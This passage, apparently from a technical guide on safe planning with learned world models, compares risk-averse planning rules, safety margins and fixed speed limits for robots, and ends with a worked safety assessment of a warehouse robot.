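| Uncertainty penalty | $\max_a \{\mathbb{E}_{\hat p}[G(a)] - \lambda\,u(a)\}$ | The weight, $\lambda$ |
| Worst case over several models | $\max_a \min_{m \in M} \mathbb{E}_m[G(a)]$ | The set of models, $M$ |

### Averaging the worst outcomes

Suppose the planner uses CVaR over the worst 5% of outcomes. If the model has the fall at its true 2%, this worst 5% consists of the 2% of trips that end in a fall, worth 10 − 1,000 = −990 points each, and another 3% that earn 10. The short route's score is

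$$\frac{0.02 \times (-990) + 0.03 \times 10}{0.05} = -390$$

If the probability of a fall is 0.2%, the same calculation gives −30. Both scores are below 6, so the planner takes the safe route. If the model omits the fall, every predicted trip earns 10, so the worst 5% also average 10 and the planner takes the short route.

For any fall probability $q$ up to 5%, the score is $10 - 20{,}000q$, so CVaR has the same effect here as raising the penalty for a fall from 1,000 to 20,000. The planner avoids the stairs whenever the model's estimate of $q$ exceeds 0.02%, compared with 0.4% under expected return. With CVaR, the model can underestimate the risk almost a hundredfold before the planner makes the wrong choice.

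These scores assume that the planner knows the model's probabilities exactly. If it instead samples 20 rollouts, the worst 5% is a single rollout. When the probability of a fall is 0.2%, there is a 96% chance that none of the 20 rollouts includes a fall, and the short route then scores 10.

CVaR also rejects routes that are better on average. If the true chance of a fall were 0.1%, the short route would be worth 9 points, but its CVaR would be −10. Over 1,000 trips, a planner using CVaR would on average avoid one fall and earn 3,000 fewer points, with the penalty for that fall already included. Using CVaR would be worthwhile only if a fall is much worse than the 1,000-point penalty reflects.

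### Limiting the probability of harm

A chance constraint limits the probability of harm, so the designer does not have to set a penalty for a fall. With a limit of 0.1% per trip, the planner rejects the short route whether its model estimates the probability of a fall at 2% or 0.2%, even if the designer has set the penalty far too low. The planner still accepts the route if its model does not include the possibility of a fall.

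The designer has to allow for the model's errors when setting the risk limit. A 1% limit should rule out the short route, whose true risk is 2%, but a model that underestimates the risk tenfold would put it at 0.2% and allow the route. Small risks also add up over many trips. A robot that takes 1,000 trips, each with a 0.1% chance of a fall, has a 63% chance of falling at least once. Checking such a low limit by sampling is slow, since it takes 2,995 rollouts without a fall to show with 95% confidence that the model's probability of a fall is below 0.1%.

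Sometimes no available action meets the limit. The designer then has to specify what the robot does instead, because the rule itself doesn't.

### Penalising uncertainty

An uncertainty penalty lowers an action's score when the model's predictions about it are uncertain, whether or not they include harm. MOPO and MOReL, two methods from 2020, used such penalties when training policies on predicted experience. *COPlanner* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2023) adds up the disagreement among an ensemble of models along each candidate's rollout and subtracts a multiple of it from the predicted reward. It looks several steps ahead because one-step predictions are often accurate, so disagreement after a single step may not separate the candidates.

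COPlanner applies this penalty only to predicted experience. When the agent acts in the real environment, COPlanner turns the same term into a bonus for exploring, which could send a robot towards the stairs.

Unlike CVaR or a probability limit, an uncertainty penalty can sometimes protect against an omitted outcome. If the training data contain few trips near stairs, the networks' predictions of how the robot moves there may differ, even though none of them includes a fall. A penalty of more than 4 points would then make the robot take the safe route. But at the true risk, the robot has a 36% chance of passing the stairs 50 times without falling. After training on those trips, the networks may all predict the same safe passage, and the penalty would shrink towards zero.

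The weight $\lambda$ is hard to choose because disagreement and reward have different units. If the weight is too low, the robot takes the stairs, and if it is too high, the robot also avoids a harmless corridor with an unfamiliar carpet.

### Taking the worst case over several models

A planner can also score each action with several models and keep the lowest score. Suppose one model omits the fall and another gives it a probability of 0.2%. The short route scores 10 with the first model and 8 with the second, so its lowest score is 8 and the planner still takes it. If a third model gives the fall a probability of 2%, the lowest score drops to −10 and the planner takes the safe route. The planner therefore chooses the safe route only if at least one model gives the fall a probability above 0.4%.

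Training five networks on the same recordings is unlikely to produce a model that predicts falls if none of the recordings contains one. A developer can instead build such a model, for example by copying the simulator and adding a rule that the robot has a 2% chance of falling whenever a wheel comes within 20 cm of an edge.

The next table shows which route the planner takes under four of the rules. In the last column, the model uses the correct probability of a fall, 2%, but the designer set the penalty at 100 points instead of 1,000.

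| Rule | Fall at 2% | Fall at 0.2% | Fall omitted | Penalty too low |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected return | Safe | Short | Short | Short |
| CVaR over the worst 5% | Safe | Safe | Short | Safe |
| Limit of 0.1% on falls | Safe | Safe | Short | Safe |
| Worst case, with a second model that has the fall at 2% | Safe | Safe | Safe | Short |

A second model doesn't help in the last column because both models use the same penalty.

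Adding models can also make the choice worse. Suppose a fourth model wrongly gives the safe route a 5% chance of a fall. The safe route's worst case is then 6 − 50 = −44, below the short route's −10, so the planner chooses the short route. Random errors have a similar effect. The lowest of many noisy scores tends to be too low, just as the highest tends to be too high, so the planner avoids actions whose predictions are merely noisy.

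### Planning with a limit on cost

Researchers have built several planners that keep safety costs separate from rewards. Ma, Bastani and colleagues (2021), in *Conservative and Adaptive Penalty for Model-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, introduced a method called CAP. Instead of lowering the reward of uncertain actions, it raises their predicted cost. The planner maximises reward subject to

$$\mathbb{E}_{\hat p}\left[\sum_t \gamma^t \big(c(s_t,a_t) + \kappa\,u(s_t,a_t)\big)\right] \le C$$

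where $c$ is the predicted cost, $u$ the model's uncertainty, $\kappa$ a weight and $C$ the limit. If the added term is at least as large as the effect of the model's errors for every state and action, any policy that meets this limit in the model also meets the real one.

For a finite number of states $|S|$ and actions $|A|$, Ma and colleagues give a penalty that achieves this with probability $1-\delta$:

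$$u(s,a) = \sqrt{\frac{|S|}{8\,n(s,a)} \ln\frac{4|S||A|}{\delta}}$$

Here $n(s,a)$ is the number of times the data contain action $a$ in state $s$. Because the penalty depends on this count, an action the robot has rarely tried gets a large penalty whatever the model predicts. The penalty can therefore account for a fall that the model omits, provided the fallen state is on the list of states and has a cost.

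However, the formula needs a lot of data to produce a small penalty. With 100 states, four actions and $\delta = 5\%$, the penalty is 1.14 after 100 tries of an action and takes about 13,000 tries to fall to 0.1. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that the penalty can be so large that no policy meets the limit. For continuous states, they use a heuristic measure of uncertainty instead, so the guarantee no longer holds.

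They then adjust $\kappa$ after each real episode:

$$\kappa \leftarrow \max\{0,\; \kappa + \eta\,(J_c - C)\}$$

where $J_c$ is the cost the episode actually incurred and $\eta$ controls the size of each adjustment. With a limit of 10 and $\eta = 0.1$, an episode that costs 25 raises $\kappa$ by 1.5, and one that costs 4 lowers it by 0.6. This works when costs are frequent and tolerable. For a rare, severe harm it works badly. Unless the limit is zero, every uneventful episode makes the planner less cautious, and only an actual harm makes it more cautious again.

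*SafeDreamer* (Huang, Ji and colleagues, 2023) plans with a learned cost model and a version of the cross-entropy method. In each round, the planner samples action sequences, predicts their rewards and costs, and scales each predicted cost up to a whole episode. For example, one collision in a 15-step rollout corresponds to about 67 in a 1,000-step episode. If enough sequences stay below the cost limit, the planner keeps the highest-reward sequences among them. Otherwise, it keeps those with the lowest predicted cost, even if they exceed the limit.

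A variant of SafeDreamer also subtracts a multiple of the long-term cost from the reward, and raises that multiple when the cost in real episodes exceeds a limit. Huang and colleagues report nearly zero cost on the tasks they tried in Safety-Gymnasium, a set of simulated navigation tasks. They also note that as the limit approached zero, earlier methods tended to either exceed it or fail to complete the task. SafeDreamer's world model learns costs from the agent's experience, so it can't be expected to predict a kind of harm the agent has never encountered.

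### How much does a safety margin help?

Younger (2026), in *Successive Convexification in Learned World Models for Safe Offline Planning*, tested a more direct way to impose safety. A simulated point robot had to reach a series of goals without entering hazards, and an episode ended at the first violation. The world models learned from fixed recordings that included violations. One network predicted the distance to the nearest violation. The planner subtracted a safety margin from this distance and allowed the remainder to shrink by at most 5% per step. With a margin of 20 cm, a robot 70 cm from a hazard could move 2.5 cm closer, while a robot 30 cm away could move only 0.5 cm.

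A sampling planner can only rank or discard the sequences it draws. Successive convexification uses the safety rule to direct the search. It approximates the model near the current plan with straight lines, solves that simpler problem exactly, then repeats this around the new plan. Younger allowed up to 40 rounds, starting from a plan found by a small MPPI search, and compared the method with larger MPPI and cross-entropy searches that had about the same computing time.

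In the main comparison, the combined method violated the safety rule in 21% of episodes and each sampling method in 25%. Successive convexification without the sampled start failed in 58%. With 240 episodes per planner, the difference between the combined method and sampling could be due to chance, and it disappeared when Younger pooled all six models trained for the same 10-step horizon. Developers therefore have little reason to expect fewer violations from the combined method than from sampling.

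The size of the margin mattered much more. On the easier task, with eight hazards, raising the margin from 0 to 50 cm cut the combined method's violations from 57% to 7%. Average reward rose to 1.9 at 10 cm but was only 0.6 at 50 cm. On the harder task, with ten hazards and ten vases to avoid, violations fell from 37% with no margin to 13% at 10 and 20 cm, then rose to 43% at 50 cm.

The harder task was too crowded for the larger margin. With 50 cm added, the no-go zones around the 20 objects have a combined area of about 35 square metres, counting overlaps twice, but the region containing the objects is only 16 square metres. On 26% of steps, the planner found no nearby plan that met the rule. The robot still had to act and the planner had no separate fallback, so it used a plan that broke the rule.

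For each planner, between 93% and 98% of violations followed a plan that the model had predicted would break the rule. Under the combined method, about 3% of such plans were followed by a violation within ten steps, compared with 0.04% of plans predicted to meet the rule. These models had learned from violations, and the robot's sensors measured the distance to every hazard. A model that omitted a hazard would not predict the violations involving it. A fallback that took over whenever the planner found no safe plan might have prevented many of the violations.

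Younger also tested whether a planner exploits the model's errors more when it follows the model's gradients than when it uses sampling. Optimism was measured as each plan's predicted return minus the return the robot then received.

| Steps planned ahead | Range of average optimism across planners |
|---|---|
| 10 | 2.05 to 2.19 |
| 20 | 2.20 to 2.44 |
| 30 | 2.41 to 2.56 |

The combined method's optimism was within the sampling methods' range at 10 and 20 steps and 0.02 above it at 30. Younger found no evidence that the combined method exploited the model more than sampling did. Successive convexification without a sampled start was the least optimistic planner at 10 steps but the most optimistic at 20 and 30. Some optimism was expected in every planner because Younger had trained the model to value states according to the better actions in the data. The measure covers only return, so it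 doesn't show whether gradients lead a planner to plans that the model wrongly predicts to be safe.

All the planners had fewer violations when they looked further ahead. This doesn't necessarily contradict the safe horizon, which limits how far a planner with an imperfect model can look, because that limit is a worst-case guarantee. Younger also trained a separate model for each horizon, so differences between the models may account for the improvement.

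### Planning around places where the model failed

Once the robot has found an error in its model, it can plan around the error without correcting the model. *Planning and Execution using Inaccurate Models with Provable Guarantees* (Vemula, Oza and colleagues, 2020) presents a method called CMAX that does this. After each action, the robot compares the result with the model's prediction. If they differ, CMAX raises the penalty for taking that action in that state to the total number of states. Each ordinary step has a penalty of at most 1, so the planner will try even a route through every other state before repeating the action.

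In one test, a two-armed PR2 robot had to move an object that was heavier than its model assumed. The planned path lifted the object high, but the arm reached its joints' torque limits and got stuck. CMAX can handle this without estimating the object's weight, because it steers the planner away from the movements that failed.

Vemula and colleagues prove that the robot reaches its goal within $|S|^2$ steps. If it searches all states before each action, the limit is $|S|(|X|+1)$ steps, where $|X|$ is the number of state-action pairs the model gets wrong. On a grid with 100 cells and five wrong pairs, these limits are 10,000 and 600 steps. In continuous spaces, CMAX marks a region around each wrong prediction, so one wrong prediction can rule out similar movements nearby.

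The proof assumes that the robot can always reach its goal without using any action it has marked as wrong. This fails if the model is slightly wrong everywhere, for example about friction, because the robot then marks every action as wrong. To avoid this, Vemula and colleagues ignore errors small enough for a low-level controller to correct. The proof also assumes that the goal remains reachable from every state, so it doesn't apply to a robot that has fallen down a staircase and broken.

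Aguilar Martín tried a similar repair on the cart with the missing wall. When the cart stops but the model predicted it would keep moving, the planner puts a fence at the predicted position. From then on, it cuts off any rollout that reaches the fence and counts only the reward earned up to that point. If the model is right, the planner never puts up a fence and behaves as it would without the repair.

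One contact with the obstacle was enough in all 11 settings of the cart and the pendulum, but the cart lost time as a result. With the wall at position 2, the cart first touched it after about 12 of the 80 steps and still earned about 12.8 points, compared with 17.77 for a planner with the true model. With the wall at position 10, contact came after about 29 steps, and the cart earned 3.88 points, compared with 0.94 without the fence.

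Fences worked less well around the circular sticky patches, because a point moving in a plane can go around a fence and hit the patch elsewhere. The average number of contacts rose from 1.05 in the nearest setting to 4.25 in the farthest, where 7 of 20 episodes failed. In those episodes, the point sat against the patch with a fence so close that the planner cut off every rollout immediately. The planner then ranked the actions by how far they led from the fence, but driving through the patch increased that distance as much as driving around it. Across the three settings, two episodes had 28 contacts each, mostly at places the planner had already fenced.

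Aguilar Martín also proves a limit on the number of separate fences. A circular patch with a radius of 1 has room for 12 fences that are more than 0.5 apart. The limit grows with the size and dimension of the boundary, so an obstacle's surface in three dimensions could require many more. The limit doesn't cover repeated contacts at the same place.

Both methods suit model errors that delay the robot, such as failing to predict a jammed drawer or a slippery patch on an empty floor. They can't protect a person from the first collision, because the planner starts avoiding a place only after a collision there. If a harm must not happen even once, the developer has to stage the first contact with a stand-in or mark the place as one to avoid before the robot starts work.

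### Limits that don't depend on the model

A designer can restrict a robot's speed, force or working area regardless of what its model predicts. In the stair-edge example, requiring the robot to stay at least 50 cm from any stair edge rules out the short route. This limit works whether the model assigns the fall a probability of 2% or 0.2% or omits it, and even if the designer has set the penalty too low. Waymo used an area limit to keep its cars away from places at risk of flooding while it worked on a remedy.

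For speed, the designer can start from the distance within which the robot must be able to stop. If it has a reaction delay $\tau$ and brakes at $b$ metres per second squared, its speed $v$ must satisfy

$$v\tau + \frac{v^2}{2b} \le d$$

Suppose a person could step out 1 metre ahead of the delivery robot at a blind corner. With a half-second delay and braking at 0.8 metres per second squared, the robot must drive no faster than about 0.93 metres per second to stop in time. It can follow this limit without predicting that someone will appear, as long as it detects that it is approaching the corner. A speed limit also reduces the damage if a collision still happens, because halving the speed cuts the impact energy to a quarter.

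These limits should apply to the planner's final command, so that no predicted reward can outweigh them. The planner should also take the limits into account when choosing actions. Otherwise it may keep choosing a movement that the limits block, and the robot will make no progress.

Fixed limits still depend on sensors and working hardware. Without its camera markers, the leaning humanoid's position estimate would drift enough to use up a 50 cm margin in less than two minutes. A speed limit depends on working brakes and a floor that isn't slippery. Each limit also covers only the harms its designer had in mind, so a robot that stays away from stairs can still spill hot tea.

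Caution can also cause problems that safety tests alone won't detect. A force limit that protects a hand may leave an arm too weak to lift a full pot, and a robot that slows down at every corner may hold up people in the corridor. If the robot is too slow or refuses too many tasks, its owner may raise the limits or switch them off. Developers should therefore measure both how many tasks each limit blocks and how many harms it prevents, and look for cases where the robot can neither continue nor stop safely.

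## Judging whether the evidence supports deployment

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's guide to new UN rules for self-driving vehicles, contrasts this approach with requiring every vehicle to reach a single performance score. The robot's maker usually writes the safety case, and an assessor looks for weaknesses in it.

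A claim such as "this robot will not injure anyone in the packing hall" is too broad to test, so the maker splits it into smaller claims, attaches evidence to each, and argues that together they support the broad one. One smaller claim might be that the planner rejects every path on which the model predicts a collision. A thousand correct rejections are evidence that the planner acts on the model's predictions, but not that the model predicts every collision, so the maker needs a separate claim and separate tests for the collisions it misses.

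### Four levels of evidence

*Towards Safe World Models* (Wang et al.) sorts evidence into four levels according to how far a test follows the consequences of a prediction.

| Level | What a test examines | Example: a robot carrying a crate |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Whether predictions and their stated uncertainty are right | Does the model predict that a loose crate will slide off in a sharp turn? |
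| Planning | Whether model errors change the planner's choice | Does the planner choose the sharp turn anyway? |
| Behaviour | What happens when the robot acts | How often does a crate fall, and how close are people? |
| Operational | Monitoring, intervention, recovery and updates | Does the robot stop in time when a crate shifts, and does it still do so after an update? |

Good results at one level don't guarantee good results at the next. The CureWM repair, for example, improved a model's predictions without clearly improving task success. Task success also doesn't guarantee that a model predicts well. A robot may complete a hundred trips without dropping a crate because it never had to turn sharply, even though its model still can't predict a fall.

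Wang and colleagues separately label how directly a result tests the world model. E1 means the study tested the model or its contribution to decisions, E2 that it tested a neighbouring component such as a safety filter, and E3 that it tested a whole system without isolating the model. E4 is background material. The labels do not grade the evidence, and an assessor may learn more about safety from a year of driving without an accident, which is E3, than from a measurement of average prediction error, which is E1.

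To find out whether a difference between two models matters for safety, they compare the decisions that follow from each:

$$\mathrm{DCE}(M, M') = \mathbf{1}\big[\,G(M, z, A) \neq G(M', z, A)\,\big]$$

Here $G$ lists the safety-relevant decisions in state $z$ for a set of candidate plans $A$, such as which plans are allowed and which one the planner picks. The result is 1 if anything on the list differs and 0 otherwise. In the stair-edge example, suppose $G$ records only the chosen route. If the model puts the fall probability at 0.5% instead of the true 2%, the robot still takes the safe route, so the result is 0. If the model puts it at 0.2%, the robot takes a different route, so the result is 1.

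### What each claim needs

Wang and colleagues also recommend that every claim include its operating conditions and software version, what the method changes, how the researchers measured it and on what data, and the deepest level at which they observed an effect. A claim such as "Our filter prevents 92% of collisions" omits most of this, so an assessor should treat it as incomplete.

The table lists claims that a safety case for a robot planner would usually need.

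| Claim | Level | Evidence it needs | Evidence that does not suffice |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model can predict each harm on the hazard list | Model | Commands that cause the harm to a stand-in, compared with the prediction | Low average error or realistic video |
| It makes the harm probable enough to change the choice | Model | Repeated trials of the risky action, with a range for the true rate | One predicted example of the harm |
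| The planner avoids the harm when a safer action exists | Planning | The planner's choices, checked against an independent reference | A high AUROC or a good ranking of policies |
| The cost of each harm reflects its severity | Planning | Injury data, and a test of whether the cost changes the choice | A penalty somewhere in the code |
| The robot keeps clear of people | Behaviour | Contacts and near misses with dummies, per hour or per encounter | A collision-free run in the planner's own model |
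| Speed and area limits work even if the model is wrong | Behaviour | Commands that deliberately exceed the limits | The planner's predictions that it will obey them |
| An alarm leads to a safe response in time | Operational | The time from the start of the hazard to an effective response, compared with the time available | A high detection rate |
| An update has not removed any protection | Operational | The old and new versions on the same fixed scenarios, plus new ones | Better task success |

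Near misses need a definition, such as passing within 30 cm of a person at more than 0.3 metres per second. Without one, the maker can decide after each event whether to count it. The assessor also needs to know how often the robot stopped or gave up, because a robot that stops on every trip will have few collisions.

According to Wang and colleagues, a collision-free test supports a claim only about the version, controller, surroundings and amount of exposure tested. If the maker then mounts the camera lower or adds a faster motor, the result may no longer apply.

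### When the test bench is itself a world model

Some developers test policies inside a world model by feeding it the policy's commands and counting how many predicted videos show success. This is cheaper than running the robot, but optimism bias can inflate the success count.

In *DreamTrue*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) measured this effect for two world models, Ctrl-World and their own, also called DreamTrue. Four policies attempted three two-armed tasks, such as handing over a block, in the RoboTwin physics simulator. Each policy made ten attempts at each task in each visual setting, for 240 attempts in total. Each world model generated videos from the opening images and recorded commands. People who didn't know which model had made a video then judged whether it showed success.

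If $s$ is a policy's success rate in RoboTwin, the line fitted to Ctrl-World's results is

$$\hat s = 0.919\,s + 0.087$$

A policy that succeeds 10% of the time therefore appears to succeed about 18% of the time. A true rate of 90% appears as 91%, so the overestimate is largest for the worst policies. Li and colleagues attribute the overestimate to videos that show a completed task after a failed grasp. DreamTrue's line, $\hat s = 1.032\,s - 0.009$, is much closer to the truth and gives 9.4% for a true rate of 10%.

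| | Ctrl-World | DreamTrue |
|---|---|---|
| Failures shown as successes | 26 of 144 | 12 of 144 |
| Successes shown as failures | 13 of 96 | 11 of 96 |
| Overall success rate (true rate: 40%) | 45.4% | 40.4% |
| Average error per group of ten attempts | 12.92 points | 7.08 points |
| Rank correlation with the true rates | 0.850 | 0.937 |

DreamTrue's overall success rate is nearly exact because its 12 false successes and 11 false failures almost cancel out. Someone approving a particular movement can't rely on that rate, because each false success is a failure that DreamTrue predicted as a success.

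The test compared two different models, so the lower average error does not isolate the effect of DreamTrue's training method. DreamTrue had also trained on recordings from RoboTwin, the simulator that supplied the true outcomes. The test used no real robot, so the error on hardware could be larger.

Li and colleagues tested the method, counterfactual post-training, on its own in a separate experiment. They shifted the end point of recorded arm movements, had the model generate videos of the altered movements, and rewarded it for videos without visible defects, such as an object rising after the gripper has missed it. On 160 altered movements, the share of videos in which people found a faulty interaction fell from 48.12% to 6.25%.

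This is strong evidence that the videos became more plausible but weaker evidence that they became correct, because no recording shows what the altered movements would have done. If the gripper in the video misses a cup and the cup stays still, the video has no visible defect, even if the real gripper would have knocked the cup over. Li and colleagues acknowledge that hidden contacts could lead the method to reward physically wrong videos.

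### Why a correct ranking does not give a failure rate

Ctrl-World's rank correlation of 0.850 can be good enough for a test bench if the developer only wants to pick the best of several policies for further testing. However, rank correlation, like AUROC, depends only on the order of the numbers it compares, not their size. If every reading followed Ctrl-World's fitted line exactly, the ranking would be perfect, but the worst policies would still look much better than they are.

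The problem is more serious for rare injuries. Suppose three planners injure someone on 1, 10 and 100 of every million trips, but the test-bench estimates are 0.01, 0.1 and 1 per million. The estimates rank the planners correctly but are all a hundred times too low. If the owner accepts at most 0.5 injuries per million trips, all three planners should fail, but the first two would pass based on these estimates.

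A developer could try to correct the readings by applying the fitted line in reverse, which turns 18% into 10%. But the line is based on only three tasks and four policies, and some groups of attempts fell far from it. It also describes only task success, so it can't convert predicted injuries into real ones.

### Testing the test bench

A test bench can't reveal an error it shares with the planner's model. If Aguilar Martín's cart were tested in the model without the wall, it would drive right, pass the wall's position and collect the larger reward, so the planner would score excellently for a decision that pins the cart against the real wall. Separately trained models can also share gaps, as the members of an ensemble do, so the assessor should ask whether the test bench and the planner's model learned from the same data.

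Wang and colleagues recommend giving the world model and an independent reference the same starting states and the same candidate plans. The reference can be a more detailed simulator or a controlled physical test. If the model picks plan $\hat\tau$ and the reference's best allowed plan is $\tau^*$, the loss is

$$U_{\text{ref}}(\tau^*) - U_{\text{ref}}(\hat\tau)$$

where $U_{\text{ref}}$ is a plan's value according to the reference. In the stair-edge example, a planner that takes the short route loses $6 - (-10) = 16$ points. They also advise counting separately how many dangerous plans the model accepts and how many safe plans it rejects.

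This comparison covers only the listed candidates. If every plan on the list is dangerous, the robot will still choose a dangerous one, even if the model ranks them perfectly. The assessor therefore also has to check that the search proposes a safe plan when one exists.

### What current rules ask of simulation evidence

The most detailed recent requirements apply to road vehicles. In June 2026, a UN forum on vehicle rules adopted Regulation No. 185 on automated driving. It covers cars, buses, goods vehicles and some light four-wheelers, according to GlobalAutoRegs (2026), a site that tracks such rules. UN News (2026) reports that manufacturers must have an audited system for managing safety throughout a vehicle's life, and their virtual testing tools must meet strict credibility criteria.

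According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), Japan's representative explained at the forum's March discussion that the drafts rely more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring in service than on fixed tests with pass marks. A manufacturer therefore can't rely on a simulator's score alone. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems* reports that the January draft of a companion text, the Global Technical Regulation, requires manufacturers to demonstrate the credibility of track and road tests as well as simulations, and to report serious events after vehicles enter service.

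An amendment to the companion text, described in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), requires manufacturers to document the scope of each simulation toolchain and identify its limitations. For a world model, those limitations should include the harms it can't represent. The table in the hazard audit provides much of this information.

The rules leave difficult questions open. GlobalAutoRegs reports that a workshop on replacing some physical vehicle tests with virtual ones had not settled how to define levels of credibility or handle uncertainties and safety margins. NHTSA (2026) asked for public comments on the draft Global Technical Regulation, including on how it might relate to future US rules.

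None of these UN rules apply to household or warehouse robots. ISO 21448, also a road-vehicle standard, covers hazards that arise without any malfunction, such as when a planner works as designed but its model is missing a wall. UL 4600, a standard for autonomous products, is built around a safety case. Industrial robots sold in the EU come under machinery law, and the Machinery Regulation adopted in 2023 set January 2027 as its date of application. The regulation excludes some household appliances, so the maker of a household robot has to check which law covers its product.

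Makers of other robots can still follow the approach of the vehicle rules by writing a safety case, stating what their simulator leaves out, and reporting what happens after the robot starts work.

### A worked assessment of a warehouse robot

Suppose a company wants to use a wheeled robot to carry crates through a warehouse where people collect goods on foot. The company asks for permission to run the robot everywhere at up to 2 metres per second. A learned world model predicts the motion of the robot, its crates and any people in view, and the planner compares 20 paths at a time. The figures in this example are invented.

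The assessor starts with the hazard list. A person could step out from between the shelves, a crate could slide off in a turn, or the robot could hit someone kneeling behind a pallet or stop in front of a fire exit.

The company offers three pieces of evidence. Its model predicts positions with an average error of 2 cm on 5,000 recorded trips. The planner completed 20,000 trips inside the model without hitting anyone. The model also ranks different planner settings almost correctly, with a rank correlation of 0.95.

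This evidence is not enough to support deployment. The recorded trips contain no collisions or falling crates, and the 20,000 trips used the same model as the planner. The ranking helps the company choose a setting but doesn't show that the top-ranked one is safe. The assessor asks for four more tests.

To check the planner's choices, the assessor prepares 60 scenes with 20 candidate paths each and runs them in another supplier's simulator, in which people step out from between the shelves. Of the 1,200 paths, 300 lead to a collision, and the world model misclassifies 36 of those (12%) as safe. These 36 are only 3% of all the paths, so a planner choosing at random would pick one in about two of the 60 scenes. The real planner picks a misclassified path in six scenes, all at the ends of aisles. The assessor concludes that the safety case can't rely on the planner there.

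A robot takes 0.4 seconds to react and brakes at 1 metre per second squared, so it needs 2.8 metres to stop from 2 metres per second but only 0.33 metres from 0.5 metres per second. In tests, a dummy representing a person is moved into its path half a metre ahead. The robot hits the dummy in all 20 runs at 2 metres per second and stops in time in all 20 at 0.5. Twenty successes are too few to establish a very low failure rate, so the assessor relies mainly on the stopping distance and uses the runs to check the calculation.

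A person could step out closer than 0.33 metres, so the company fits a padded bumper and measures the force of a collision at 0.5 metres per second. The force is below the limit the site's safety engineer set for contact with a person's legs.

**Carrying crates.** In 40 sharp turns at 2 metres per second, 12 foam-filled crates slide off. The model fails to predict 11 of these falls, so its optimism bias is 92%. At 1 metre per second, the sideways acceleration is a quarter as large and no crate falls in 40 turns. The company limits turns to this speed and adds a raised rim to the deck. The assessor doesn't require a better model for this hazard, because the speed limit and the rim don't depend on the model's predictions.

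The robot's laser scanner fails to detect a dummy kneeling behind a pallet in all ten runs. Slowing the robot down wouldn't make the dummy visible to the scanner, so the assessor excludes the robot from aisles 9 to 14, where staff kneel to restock shelves.

The assessor refuses permission for the whole warehouse at 2 metres per second but approves a limited trial of software version 3.2.

| Condition | Requirement | Trigger for withdrawing permission |
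|---|---|---|
| Area | Main corridor and aisles 1 to 8, with no stopping at fire exits | The robot leaves this area, blocks an exit, or the layout changes |
| Speed | At most 1 m/s, and 0.5 m/s within 3 metres of an aisle end | The log shows a higher speed |
| Braking | At least 0.7 m/s² in a daily test | The test fails |
| Load | One layer of crates, inside the rim | A crate falls |
| People | No kneeling work in aisles 1 to 8 while the robot runs | Any contact with a person, or two near misses in 100 hours |
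| Software | Version 3.2 only | Any change without a new assessment |

The motor controller enforces the speed and area limits, so the planner can't override them. Braking at 0.7 metres per second squared, the robot needs 0.38 metres to stop from 0.5 metres per second, which is still less than the half metre in the dummy test. A wet floor could lengthen that distance during a shift, so staff have to stop the robot if they find a spill.

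The robot checks its evidence before each movement. Ma and colleagues recommend checking whether observations are fresh, whether the model applies to the situation, whether evidence supports the risk estimate, and whether the fallback is still possible. This robot stops if its scanner data is more than 0.1 seconds old, its load is outside the tested range, or it no longer has room to brake. It may not stop where it would block an exit, so before it passes one, it needs enough clear space to reach the far side.

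If any trigger occurs, the shift supervisor stops the robot and staff move the crates by hand. The supervisor can't restart it to catch up on late orders. Before any restart, the assessor examines the log, finds the cause and decides whether the conditions still make sense.

The company can test a new software version in shadow mode, where it receives live sensor data and proposes movements but doesn't control the robot. The company also runs the old and new versions on the 60 fixed scenes. The assessor reviews every scene in which the chosen path changes, including those where the new choice looks better. Before the new version takes control, the company has to show it can restore version 3.2, with its original settings, and pass a short driving test within 30 minutes.

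Permission expires after 1,000 operating hours. Even if nobody is hurt in that time, that record alone wouldn't justify a higher speed, because a robot that injured someone once every 330 hours on average would still have about a 5% chance of completing 1,000 hours without an injury. Before the robot could drive faster at the aisle ends, the company would need sensors that can detect people between the shelves, and would then have to run another round of dummy tests. Before the robot could enter aisles 9 to 14, the company would have to show that it can detect someone kneeling behind a pallet, or move the restocking to hours when the robot is switched off.
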